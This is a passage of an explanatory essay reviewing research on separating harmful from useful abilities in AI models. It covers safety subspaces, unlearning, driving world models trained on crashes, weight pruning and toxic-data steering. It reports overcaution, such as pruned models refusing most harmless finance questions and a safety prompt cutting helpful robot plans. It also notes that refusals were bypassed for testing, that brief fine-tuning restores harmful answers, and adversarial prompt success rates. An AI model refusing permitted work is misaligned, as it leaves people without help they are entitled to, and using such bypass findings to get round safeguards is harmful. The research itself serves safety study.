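Some researchers have hoped to find a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights that controls safe behaviour and nothing else. Developers could then let customers fine-tune a model and cancel any change along those directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions in the difference as candidates.

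Researchers fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay along the candidate directions. This part increased mathematical ability after training on mathematics, and harmfulness after training on harmful answers, more than the part along random directions did. Any change along the candidate directions seems to have a large effect on the model, whatever the purpose of the training.

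The researchers then mixed harmful answers into the mathematics training data, so that they made up a fifth of it, and tried to remove the harm afterwards. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the mixture raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 61 to 73 per cent and a harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the candidate directions from the change reduced both effects. It reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

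Two further comparisons gave evidence against a safety subspace. If one existed, harmful training should have undone safety training by changing the same directions. But in the aligned models, harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. The representations of two sets of harmful prompts also did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled those of mathematics problems.

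These results are good evidence against filtering out harm with a few linear directions, but they do not show that harmful and useful behaviour are inseparable by any method. The two might be separable at the level of individual weights even if no small set of directions separates them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports some separation of this kind from pruning aligned models. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how readily models give harmful answers, not where they store facts about a particular toxin.

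### Robots that apply force to people

Physical contact is a hard case because the same movement can help or injure. Setting a dislocated wrist and breaking a healthy one both take a strong force on the same joint. A robot must know how wrists respond to force to set one safely, and the same knowledge would help it break one.

In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) tested three commercial models that accept images and text. They showed each model a scene and asked it to plan the force and twist that a robot arm should apply. Three tasks were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, making the first incision in a stomach operation and massaging a neck), and three were harmful (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone). The researchers ran 1,800 queries. As a safeguard, half of the prompts included a paragraph with Isaac Asimov's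 rule that a robot may not injure a human being and an instruction to stop if the answer might break that rule.

The table gives the share of queries for which each model planned a substantial force.

| Model | Harmful tasks, without and with the safeguard | Helpful tasks, without and with the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% → 0% | 31% → 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% → 32% | 44% → 25% |
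| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84% → 27% | 75% → 72% |
| Average | 53% → 19% | 50% → 38% |

On average the safeguard reduced both harmful and helpful behaviour. Helpful plans fell in the tasks that could most easily cause injury, from 49 to 30 per cent for the incision and from 67 to 53 per cent for the wrist, but stayed at 33 per cent for the neck massage. In a smaller experiment on gripping a wrist or neck, harmful plans fell from 67 to 1.7 per cent and helpful ones from 91 to 45 per cent.

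The averages overstate how closely the losses of harmful and helpful behaviour were linked. GPT-4.1 Mini lost 57 percentage points of harmful behaviour and only 3 points of helpful behaviour, while Gemini lost 23 and 19. In the gripping experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini gave a helpful plan every time, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard cut its harmful plans from every case to at most about 5 per cent of cases, since the average across the three models with the safeguard was 1.7 per cent. All three models faced the same tasks and the same rule, so much of the loss of helpful behaviour in Claude and Gemini must have come from how they applied the rule, and preventing harm did not require it.

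GPT-4.1 Mini could easily distinguish the tasks, though, because their purposes were explicit in the requests. A person who wanted to break a wrist could hide that purpose by describing the wrist as dislocated. The safeguard also changed only the prompt, so it could make the model refuse but could not produce any of the stronger degrees of inability.

The figures for helpfulness are also rough. In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues counted a plan as helpful if its force exceeded a fixed threshold, without checking that it would set a wrist. They describe their case studies as limited and reject the conclusion that robots should develop without safeguards. They are concerned with uses such as night-time care for elderly people, where a robot would often have to move or massage someone's limbs. Such a robot must judge force well, and deleting its knowledge of how bodies get hurt would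 make it more dangerous.

### Measuring separability with a trade-off curve

A single pair of results, such as drops from 53 to 19 and from 50 to 38, is a poor measure of separability, because a stricter or weaker safeguard would have given a different pair. A better test applies the same removal method at several strengths and plots the damage to useful abilities against the loss of the harmful one. If the harmful ability is separable, it falls a long way before the useful abilities suffer much. If they are entangled, the useful abilities decline in proportion to the harmful one at every strength.

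*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* works out the limits of such a curve for an ideal eraser. In the four-word example, the eraser can keep 1 bit about the word without revealing anything about its group. To keep 1.5 bits, it must reveal at least half a bit about the group, and to keep both bits, it must reveal the group completely.

Real unlearning methods often do more damage to retained knowledge than shared information would require. *TOFU* (2024) tested unlearning on facts about invented authors. Knowing about one invented author reveals almost nothing about another, so a model should in principle be able to forget some without getting worse on the rest. But models that forgot the chosen authors also got much worse on the invented authors they were supposed to remember, and somewhat worse on real ones. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that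 unlearning was harder when the material to forget and the material to keep lay close together in the model's representations. The paper's explanation is that forcing a wrong answer for one example also shifts the model's answers for nearby examples.

These studies left open whether the damage came from the model's internal arrangement, the data or the unlearning method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the method fixed. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. Biology made up about 3.7 per cent of the text. They let the biology articles change only a small group of weights, a technique related to removable modules, for a share of the training that ranged from none to all. The larger this share, the further apart the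 models' representations of biology and other subjects became.

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without deleting the special weights, and plotted the trade-off curves. They stopped each run once the model predicted biology text slightly worse than a model that had never seen the biology articles, because any further decline would have been general damage. Under two of the methods, at equal levels of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the least entangled models did. Under the third, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

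All six models learned from the same articles, so the information biology shares with other subjects was the same for each. Removing biology must have damaged their other abilities to different degrees because they stored that information differently. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed properties besides entanglement, so they cannot attribute the whole effect to entanglement. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that developers can make an ability easier to remove by preparing for the removal during training. It does not establish that the biology knowledge was gone, because it measured forgetting by the loss on biology text and did not test how quickly the models could relearn the subject.

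The shape of a curve also depends on which useful abilities it measures. Wybitul and colleagues drew separate curves for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods were not designed to protect. Unlearning harmed performance on these neighbouring subjects more than on the rest of the encyclopedia. The less entangled models still did better on them under two of the three methods, but the results for the third were unclear.

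## Why a model that cannot imagine accidents predicts badly

In the Wikipedia experiment, the damage from removing biology depended partly on how each network had stored the subject. Accidents raise a more basic problem, because a driving model is meant to predict the possible results of ordinary driving, and a collision is one of them. The bad output here is the depiction of a harmful event.

### How a planner uses a predicted crash

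A planner uses its world model to predict the future that would follow each action, scores those futures, and picks the action with the best score. If the planner has no other safeguard, it avoids a dangerous action only when the model predicts a bad result. If the model never predicts collisions, the planner scores driving into the back of a lorry about as highly as driving down an empty road.

Suppose a car is approaching a junction. Braking is worth 0.6, because it is safe but slow. Continuing is worth 1 if there is no collision and 0 if there is one. If the risk of a collision is r, continuing is worth on average

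(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0 = 1 − r

so the planner should brake whenever r is above 0.4. At a true risk of 0.8, continuing is worth only 0.2 and braking wins easily. But if the model puts the risk at 0.1, the planner values continuing at 0.9 and drives on.

A model that put the risk at 0.5 would also be quite wrong, but the error would do no harm here because the planner would still brake. Overestimates can also do harm. If the true risk is 0.05 and the model puts it at 0.5, the planner brakes unnecessarily and gives up 0.35.

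Leaving collisions out of the training data distorts a model's predictions in a specific way. A model that learned perfectly from the remaining recordings would give each future its probability on the condition that nothing went wrong. For every future without a collision, that is

p(future | scene, no collision) = p(future | scene) / (1 − r)

and every future with a collision gets probability zero. On an empty road, where r might be 0.0001, the division changes almost nothing. Where r is 0.8, it makes every safe future five times as probable as it really is. The model would therefore predict nearly all driving well and go wrong in just those scenes where the car needs a warning. Its log loss on a real collision would be infinite, but nobody would discover this from a test set that also lacked collisions.

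### Driving models trained on safe recordings

The usual driving datasets come close to this situation. Serious accidents are rare, and the drivers of the recording vehicles usually brake in time, so even the dangerous moments in the recordings nearly always end well. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias and build a model to correct it.

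The researchers adapted Stable Video Diffusion, an existing video generator, to take one camera frame and a path for the car and generate the next 25 frames. The training data combined 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes, a standard dataset, with 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 showed crashes and the rest showed uneventful driving from earlier in the same videos. The researchers repeated clips of turns five times because straight driving would otherwise have dominated. Crashes then made up 41 per cent of the training samples, a far larger share than in real driving.

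They also changed the measure of error. A video generator of this type learns by recovering a clean clip from one with added noise, and the usual error counts every part of the picture equally. Road, sky and buildings fill most of the frame, while a pedestrian about to be hit may take up very little of it. The researchers therefore multiplied the squared error at each location by

W = 1 + qA

where A is larger in the regions that other road users occupy, and q is 1 when the model has the boxes marking those road users and 0 when it doesn't. Every location keeps a weight of at least 1, so the model still has to get the background right.

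In the main test, the researchers compared their model with two earlier driving models, Vista and GEM, on 100 accident scenes from MM-AU that they had held back from training. Every scene ended in a collision involving the car with the camera. The models received one frame and the car's recorded path, but no information about how anyone else would move. Predictions started at four moments between 2 seconds and half a second before impact. The researchers also ran all three models on clips without collisions, to check whether the new one had simply learned to generate crashes everywhere.

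| Model | Collisions generated 0.5 s before a real impact | False collisions, safe MM-AU clips | False collisions, nuScenes clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Model also trained on accidents | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Little uncertainty remains half a second before impact, so the low figures for Vista and GEM are striking. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, either the car in their videos left the path it had been given, often by slowing or stopping, or the two vehicles stayed the same distance apart. In other scenes the second vehicle swerved, sped away or vanished. In one of Vista's videos, a van faded out of the picture before a side collision could happen.

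The extra accident data did not noticeably worsen the new model's videos of routine driving. On three standard measures of how closely generated video resembles real video, it did as well as the other two models or better. Its false collision rates are imprecise, because the 8 per cent on safe MM-AU clips is only four clips out of 50 and the 1 per cent on nuScenes clips is a single clip out of 100. Even a low rate matters a great deal, because real collisions are so rare. If one scene in 10,000 were half a second from an impact, a model with these detection rates and a false collision rate of 1 per cent would generate 86 real collisions and about 10,000 false ones in a million scenes. A usable car would need a far lower rate, and a test of 100 clips is too small to measure one.

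### From predicted crashes to driving decisions

The researchers then used the models to choose between paths. They took 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. In each scene, two existing driving systems had proposed different paths, and only one path succeeded. A world model generated a video of each path, and a program scored the video for safety, progress and comfort. If another road user came within half a metre of the car, the program cut the whole score by at least half, with a larger cut the earlier this happened.

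Planning with Vista gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637, and planning with the new model gave 0.783. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959. The failing paths all scored below 0.2, so these averages imply that planning picked the better path roughly 58 to 66 per cent of the time with Vista and 77 to 82 per cent with the new model, compared with 50 per cent for picking at random.

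In a smaller experiment with a real vehicle, people pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a van, sometimes from behind a parked car and sometimes in snow. A human drove the van at low speed and braked for the dummy. Afterwards, the researchers took ten camera frames from each of six trials, five from before the dummy started to cross and five from during the driver's response, and had each world model choose between continuing and braking. Before the crossing, when the van should have continued, Vista chose correctly in every frame and the new model in 90 per cent. During the response, when the van needed to brake, Vista chose correctly in 30 per cent of frames and the new model in all of them. The new model made three mistakes, all by braking too early in the last frame before the crossing.

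One of these frames closely resembles the junction example. With the new model's videos, continuing scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98. With Vista's videos, continuing scored 0.75 and braking scored 0.59, so the planner drove on towards the dummy.

These results don't show that the new model could drive a car. It takes about 23 seconds to generate four seconds of video, and it never controlled the van. Six trials are also very few, and the 60 decisions are less informative than 60 separate trials would be, because frames from the same crossing resemble each other. In the accident test, people judged by eye whether each video contained a collision. They didn't know which model had produced it, which limits bias, but each model generated only one video per starting point, and another random draw could have ended differently.

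A larger problem is that the new model differs from Vista and GEM in more than its accident data. It has a different training objective and different settings for generating video, and it was trained on other clips from the collection that supplied the test scenes. The researchers trained a version without the extra weight on road users, but none without the accident data. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap between 12 and 86 per cent came from that data.

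The recorded path may also have contained part of the answer. Each model received the car's position at four later moments. When the prediction starts half a second before the impact, all four moments come after the impact, judging by the spacing of the frames, so the path already includes any effect the crash had on the car's motion. A model trained on accidents could learn to recognise such a path, while Vista and GEM might treat a sudden halt as hard braking. The choices between paths are better evidence in this respect, because neither the driving systems' proposals nor the van's possible movements included the effects of a crash.

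### The same bias in robots

Robot models offer a cleaner test, because researchers can make a robot fail on purpose without hurting anyone. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements so that they should fail, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They defined optimism bias as the share of these failing movements for which a model still predicts success. This bias was widespread among the 12 model configurations they tested, and neither realistic video nor greater size reliably indicated that a model would follow the commanded movement. They suspect the bias comes from the training data, since robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations and their makers often filter out the failures.

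Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *World Models Dream of Success* by changing only the training data. They altered successful demonstrations to various degrees, ran the altered movements in a simulator or on a real robot arm, and fine-tuned existing models on the results together with the original data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models for the same number of steps without these results.

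On 484 failing movements in one set of simulated tasks, the comparison model predicted success about 80 per cent of the time. Four separately trained models that had learned from the altered movements did so 30 to 43 per cent of the time. On the real arm, the figure fell from 90 to 33 per cent. The new data included altered movements that had succeeded as well as ones that had failed, but the architecture, training objective and number of steps were the same. This is much stronger evidence that the data cause the bias than the driving study provides.

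In the simulated tasks, the fix raised the share of successful movements that the model mistook for failures from 31 to 38 per cent. The model still got better at distinguishing successes from failures overall. The chance that it scored a random success above a random failure rose from 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing, to 0.74. On another set of tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failing movements, but they also predicted failure for 99 per cent of successful ones.

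The kind of failure mattered as well. With equal numbers of failures, the model learned to separate success from failure far better from the altered demonstrations than from fresh recordings of a robot's own failed attempts. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because a model can fit data with only one action for each starting situation without learning what difference the action makes. It can't do so when the data show a firm grip succeeding and a loose grip failing from the same starting point.

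The models in these studies were biased against predicting failure, but not incapable of it. Vista still generated some crashes, and ordinary fine-tuning substantially changed the robot models' predictions. If a developer tried to make a model safe by leaving accidents out of its training data, anyone with the weights and enough accident videos could probably fine-tune it to predict them.

### Prophet and failures missing from the demonstrations

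One robot model seems to contradict this. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet, a video model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a dataset of real robot movements. When given unsuitable actions, Prophet still produced realistic failures, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. If a model can learn about failure from successes alone, developers might be able to leave harmful events out of the training data without making its predictions worse.

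Zhang and colleagues show these failures as examples and do not report how often Prophet predicted success when it should have predicted failure. There is some indirect evidence that the failures Prophet did predict carried information about real ones. They trained a robot's control program inside Prophet with a method that compares several attempts and reinforces the better ones, so the program would have learned nothing if every attempt had ended in success. With the version of Prophet fine-tuned on BRIDGE, one small control program's success rate on simulated tasks rose from 23 to 41 per cent.

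But Prophet was trained on much more than the BRIDGE successes. Zhang and colleagues started from Cosmos-Predict2, a general video model, and trained it further on a mixture of robot datasets that yielded more than 31 million sampled trajectories. Some of these datasets have "Play" in their names, which usually means that objects were handled freely, without a set task. The researchers excluded data with poor resolution or unreliable position readings, but they never describe the mixture as free of failures. Prophet may well have learned what a missed grasp looks like before it was trained on BRIDGE.

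A missed grasp is also easy to assemble from familiar parts, because every successful demonstration includes moments when the arm moves and moments when the cup stays still. A crash adds crumpling metal and violent changes of direction, which safe driving never shows. This can only be part of the explanation, because Vista often went wrong before the point of impact, when it failed to show the gap closing. The variety of actions in Prophet's earlier training may have mattered more, which would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that models learn what an action does by seeing different actions tried from the same starting point.

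Prophet shows that leaving failures out of the last stage of training does not reliably stop a model from depicting them, but it does not show that a model can learn about failures from successes alone.

### Warnings without pictures

A driving system can predict a crash without generating a video of it. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a system whose world model predicts the positions of nearby vehicles rather than images of them. In 250 test episodes, it flagged 93 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of safe ones. A simple rule that assumes every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction flagged about as many dangerous actions, but wrongly flagged 17 per cent of safe ones. In replayed traffic, the car collided in nearly half of the episodes when it used neither method, in 2.8 per cent when it used the world model and in 1.8 per cent when it used the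 simple rule.

The simple rule was not trained on accidents or any other data. It works because a collision is two vehicles in the same place at the same time. This is a stronger argument against an accident-free model than the comparison of datasets. A model that correctly predicts where two vehicles will be has already predicted whether they will collide, so it can miss the collision only by getting the positions wrong. Vista made this kind of error when its videos removed the van or stopped the gap from closing.

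Another project, *DevGRU* (Han, Kim and Kim, 2026), taught an indoor robot about danger by training it on about 10,000 samples with collisions and 10,000 without. Some of the collision samples came from letting an earlier version of the robot, trained only on safe runs, bump into things. A separate network estimates the probability of a collision from a depth image, without generating an image of the result.

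Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, trained a planner to avoid unsafe paths, using examples of such paths instead of accident videos. The examples ran on average between 0.3 and 1 metre from a human driver's path but got a score of zero from an automatic safety evaluator. The planner scored 40.4 on a set of hard scenes, 4 per cent higher than the best comparable system, and 93.3 on routine scenes, against 92.9. It could learn which paths to avoid only because the evaluator could already recognise dangerous ones.

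A developer worried about fake accident footage could therefore ship a model that outputs positions or probabilities but no video. The car would still give its warnings. This limits what the product can show, but the limit is weak because someone could pass the positions to a separate video generator. With the Wisconsin model, a user can already draw a path for another vehicle, including a collision course, and get matching video, sometimes with dented bodywork and a shaking camera. Engineers want this for testing, but it would be just as useful for insurance fraud.

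### Predicting an accident and knowing how to make a weapon

For driving, the view that a competent world model must be capable of harmful outputs is largely right, because a model that cannot predict crashes is a worse model of traffic. Developers can still restrict who sees depicted crashes.

Hazardous know-how is less closely tied to ordinary prediction than accidents are. Every driving model has to predict the positions of cars, and those positions determine whether two cars collide. The steps for making a virus more transmissible, however, do not follow from anything that most users want predicted. A model can forecast an outbreak from the rate at which people infect each other without containing any method for raising that rate. It could also warn that an experiment is dangerous without containing the protocol, just as a doctor can treat a poisoning without the recipe for the poison.

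Safety knowledge cannot always be separated from harmful knowledge. Anyone who learns that two household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed has received both a safety warning and a recipe. As with a collision, a model cannot warn of the danger without also describing how to cause it.

An accurate model of consequences also lets its user search for harmful actions. A planner that can find the safest path can find the most dangerous one if somebody reverses the scores. The NAVSIM test had only two paths to compare, but someone looking for a pathogen protocol this way would have to search an enormous number of procedures. They would also need a model that predicted each laboratory step accurately enough to identify the few procedures that work.

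## Recognising harm and producing it

Developers can't remove crashes from a driving model without making it worse, but they may be able to remove a model's capacity for harmful conduct without the same loss. A moderation tool has to recognise abuse, and a program that warns people about fraud has to recognise how swindlers write, but neither has to be able to abuse or defraud anyone.

A language model writes by predicting text, however, so making it unable to write a swindler's letter unavoidably makes it worse at predicting real ones. It might still recognise such a letter as fraudulent and explain why, because it would only have to write "yes" or an explanation.

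Orgad and colleagues tested whether models can keep this understanding of harm after losing the ability to produce harmful outputs. They pruned three aligned models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, by setting selected weights to zero.

### Choosing the weights to prune

The researchers first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They measured the log loss L of each answer, given the request, and computed a score for every weight W:

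I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

The second factor is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1. Zeroing it would raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1, making that answer less probable. If the gradient were +0.2, zeroing the same weight would make the harmful answer more probable. The researchers therefore considered only weights whose average score over all the answers was negative. The score is an approximation, because a gradient gives the change in loss accurately only for small changes in a weight, and the formula treats each weight separately.

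They then computed a second score from 412 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction might be important for ordinary work. Finally, they listed the top fraction q of weights for harmful answers, crossed out any that were also in the top fraction p for ordinary answers, and zeroed the rest:

S(p, q) = S<sub>harmful</sub>(q) − S<sub>ordinary</sub>(p)

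The minus sign here means a set difference. If the harmful list contained weights 1 to 5 and the ordinary list contained weights 4 to 9, only weights 1, 2 and 3 would become zero.

The researchers chose p and q by trying different values on a separate set of harmful requests. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether it complied with the request and how specific and relevant it was. They looked for settings that kept this score below 0.1 with the least damage to accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The chosen settings zeroed only about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

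### The effect on harmful answers

An aligned model's refusals would hide what it can still do, so the researchers tested the models with their safeguards bypassed in three ways. Pruning greatly reduced harmful answers each time. When the pruned models could not refuse, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Zeroing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful or ordinary answers, so the reduction depended on which weights the researchers pruned.

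Pruning weights for one type of harm also substantially reduced the other type in almost every pair tested. In one pair, the researchers chose weights using only requests for malware, left out any that also involved violating someone's privacy, and then tested the model on privacy violations. These results suggest that different types of harmful answer depend on at least some of the same weights.

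How much harmful ability remained depended on the test. On the requests used for tuning, with refusals disabled, the best settings reduced harmfulness by 92 to 97 per cent while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. These figures overstate the reduction, because the researchers picked the best of many settings on the same requests. On a separate set of requests, the Llama model's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

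Llama was also vulnerable to an attack that uses only a very long prompt. At the longest prompt length tested, pruning reduced its score from 0.43 to 0.24, while both pruned Qwen models scored about 0.02 or less. So in Llama, pruning did not even achieve suppression, the degree of inability at which no wording of a request gets the output.

### The cost to ordinary abilities

Pruning had a fairly small effect on most general benchmark scores. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent in Llama and from 69 to 65 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Instruction-following scores fell most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

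The researchers tested for this excess caution with harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 70.1 per cent of them, up from 2.3 per cent. The Qwen models still answered nearly all the questions, but the smaller one began 73 per cent of its replies with an apology and the larger one 46 per cent. Most of this damage did not show up on the standard benchmarks.

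Predictions of ordinary text also got slightly worse. Perplexity, which is calculated from the average log loss, rose on Wikipedia text from 6.8 to 7.1 in Llama and from 5.2 to 5.6 in the smaller Qwen model. The average loss therefore rose by about 0.06 and 0.11 bits per prediction. Wikipedia contains few answers to harmful requests, and forgetting a rare subject should raise the average loss by far less than this. Some of the pruned weights therefore probably also contribute to ordinary prediction.

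### Understanding after pruning

Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by asking the models whether requests were harmful, and explanation by asking what made them harmful. For the first three rows of the table, they bypassed refusals to see what the models could still do. The last two rows show how often the models refused without this bypass.

| Measure, before → after pruning | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
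| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Refusals to classify | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |

The first three rows are evidence that recognising harm and producing it depend partly on different weights. The pruned models had largely lost the ability to write harmful answers but could still explain fairly well what was wrong with the requests. But Llama wrongly flagged nearly a third of harmless requests, too many for a moderation tool, and the Qwen model usually refused to classify anything unless the researchers bypassed its refusals. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not ready to be used as a defence.

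They also tried to remove the models' ability to recognise harm while leaving other abilities intact. This worked in the smaller Qwen model but not in Llama, where recognition, factual accuracy and coherence declined together. In Llama, at least, recognising harm was harder to separate from general competence than producing it was.

### The knowledge that remains

The method works better for some abilities than for others. As a control, the researchers used the same procedure to remove the weights most important for answering 1,000 TriviaQA questions. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. They concluded that the separation they had found was a property of harmful answers and not something their method would produce for any target.

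This control is a limited test of hazardous knowledge, because TriviaQA covers a huge range of facts and a developer might want to remove only a few protocols. Detailed harmful answers also need facts, so a model that forgets facts in general should get worse at giving them. The result does suggest that the researchers mostly removed something other than the facts in the harmful answers.

Further training supports this reading. After fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to give harmful answers, though some answers had the format of harmful instructions with little usable content. Thirty examples could hardly have taught a model so many subjects from nothing, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. Pruning therefore falls short of absence, the degree at which a model would have to relearn the material at length.

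Orgad and colleagues say that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. When they kept only these weights and zeroed all the others, the model stopped working. The weights are necessary only in the model as it was before further training, since fine-tuning brought much of the behaviour back. Developers therefore cannot treat them as a complete, removable source of harmful answers.

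### Why alignment training may help

Pruning separated harmful answers from other abilities much better in aligned models than in most models that had only been pretrained. When pruning lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most 5 points, it reduced harmfulness under one method of bypassing safeguards by 92 per cent in the aligned Llama model but only 48 per cent in its pretrained version. Pruning worked nearly as well in the pretrained Qwen models as in the aligned ones, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained examples of refusals.

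Instruction training alone was not enough for pruning to remove most of a model's harmfulness. Mistral-7B-Instruct has had instruction training but no explicit safety training. When its refusals were disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by 40 per cent and its accuracy by up to 10 points. In the aligned Llama and Qwen models, pruning reduced harmfulness by more than 90 per cent.

The researchers followed the change in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. They disabled refusals in the last three versions and again allowed a loss of up to 10 points. Pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The reduction was 94.1 per cent after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, and 95.6 per cent after the final stage of reinforcement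 learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

Safety training may therefore do more than teach a model to refuse. Orgad and colleagues think it also concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in fewer weights, which makes that ability easier to remove. The OLMo versions cannot prove this, because each training stage changed more than safety. The researchers say a controlled training experiment is needed to find the cause.

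Pruning also worked better in larger models. In tests on aligned Qwen models, it failed to separate harmful answers from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, separated them but did considerable damage at 7 billion, and worked best at 14 and 32 billion. If this trend continues, removing harmful behaviour could do less damage as models grow, although none of these models is close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

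### Training on toxic text

Developers have long tried to prevent abusive output by filtering toxic text out of the training data. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that this filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues tried keeping the toxic text and labelling it, so that users could ask the trained model for non-toxic text.

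Li and colleagues went further and deliberately added toxic text. They suspected that a model which rarely encounters toxicity will represent it in a direction close to those of unrelated subjects, because networks pack rare features together. They first tested this in a tiny network that had to represent 12 artificial patterns in four dimensions. For each pattern i, they measured

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|

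where v<sub>i</sub> is the pattern's direction, scaled to length 1. E<sub>i</sub> is therefore the largest overlap between this direction and any other. When the researchers gave the network more examples of the rare patterns, the overlap of those patterns fell towards the average for the others.

They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of filtered web text. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, in shares from 0 to 25 per cent. As the share rose, the models got steadily better at detecting toxic text. A moderate share also improved results on a broad test of academic knowledge.

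Probes of the models' internal representations gave a similar result, classifying text as toxic or harmless more accurately in the model trained with 25 per cent toxic data than in the one trained with none. The average gain was only about 1 percentage point, but more of that model's components allowed very accurate classification. Steering, which shifts a model's internal representations along a chosen direction while it writes, works best on components like these that represent toxicity clearly.

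Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity and compared the results on two sets of prompts. An automatic rating service scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, so a higher number means worse general modelling.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
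| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data produced more toxic outputs than the clean model. But weak steering reduced its toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts by 33 points, compared with only 5 points for the clean model, with the same small increase in loss. The advantage was less consistent on the other prompts, where strong steering of the clean model gave about the same toxicity and loss as medium steering of the model trained on toxic data. Strong steering made the latter model's toxicity very low, but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23.

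With steering, toxicity was lowest with 10 per cent toxic data and rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Training the models to prefer non-toxic answers, instead of steering them, produced a similar pattern. On the ToxiGen prompts, the toxicity score after this training was 38.9 with no toxic data, 27.5 with 10 per cent, 26.9 with 15 per cent and 29.3 with 20 per cent. Plain fine-tuning on good examples gave a much smaller improvement, from 39.3 with no toxic data to 37.6 with 10 per cent.

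The best share of toxic data probably depends on the model and the data. Besides being more toxic than filtered web pages, 4chan posts are short, informal and conversational. Because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, the models with toxic data also trained on more text overall, which may explain some of the gain in general knowledge. A control with the same amount of harmless forum conversation would have shown how much the toxicity mattered.

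This method makes toxic output easier to control, but it does not make a model incapable of it. The model learns more about toxicity, and anyone who has the weights can leave out the steering. Adversarial prompts succeeded against the model trained on 10 per cent toxic data 82 per cent of the time without steering and 38.5 per cent of the time with strong steering. Against the clean model, they succeeded 80 and 46 per cent of the time. A developer building a moderation tool might accept this, but it would not be enough for someone who wants an open-weight model that cannot write abuse.

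### How narrow harmful training spreads

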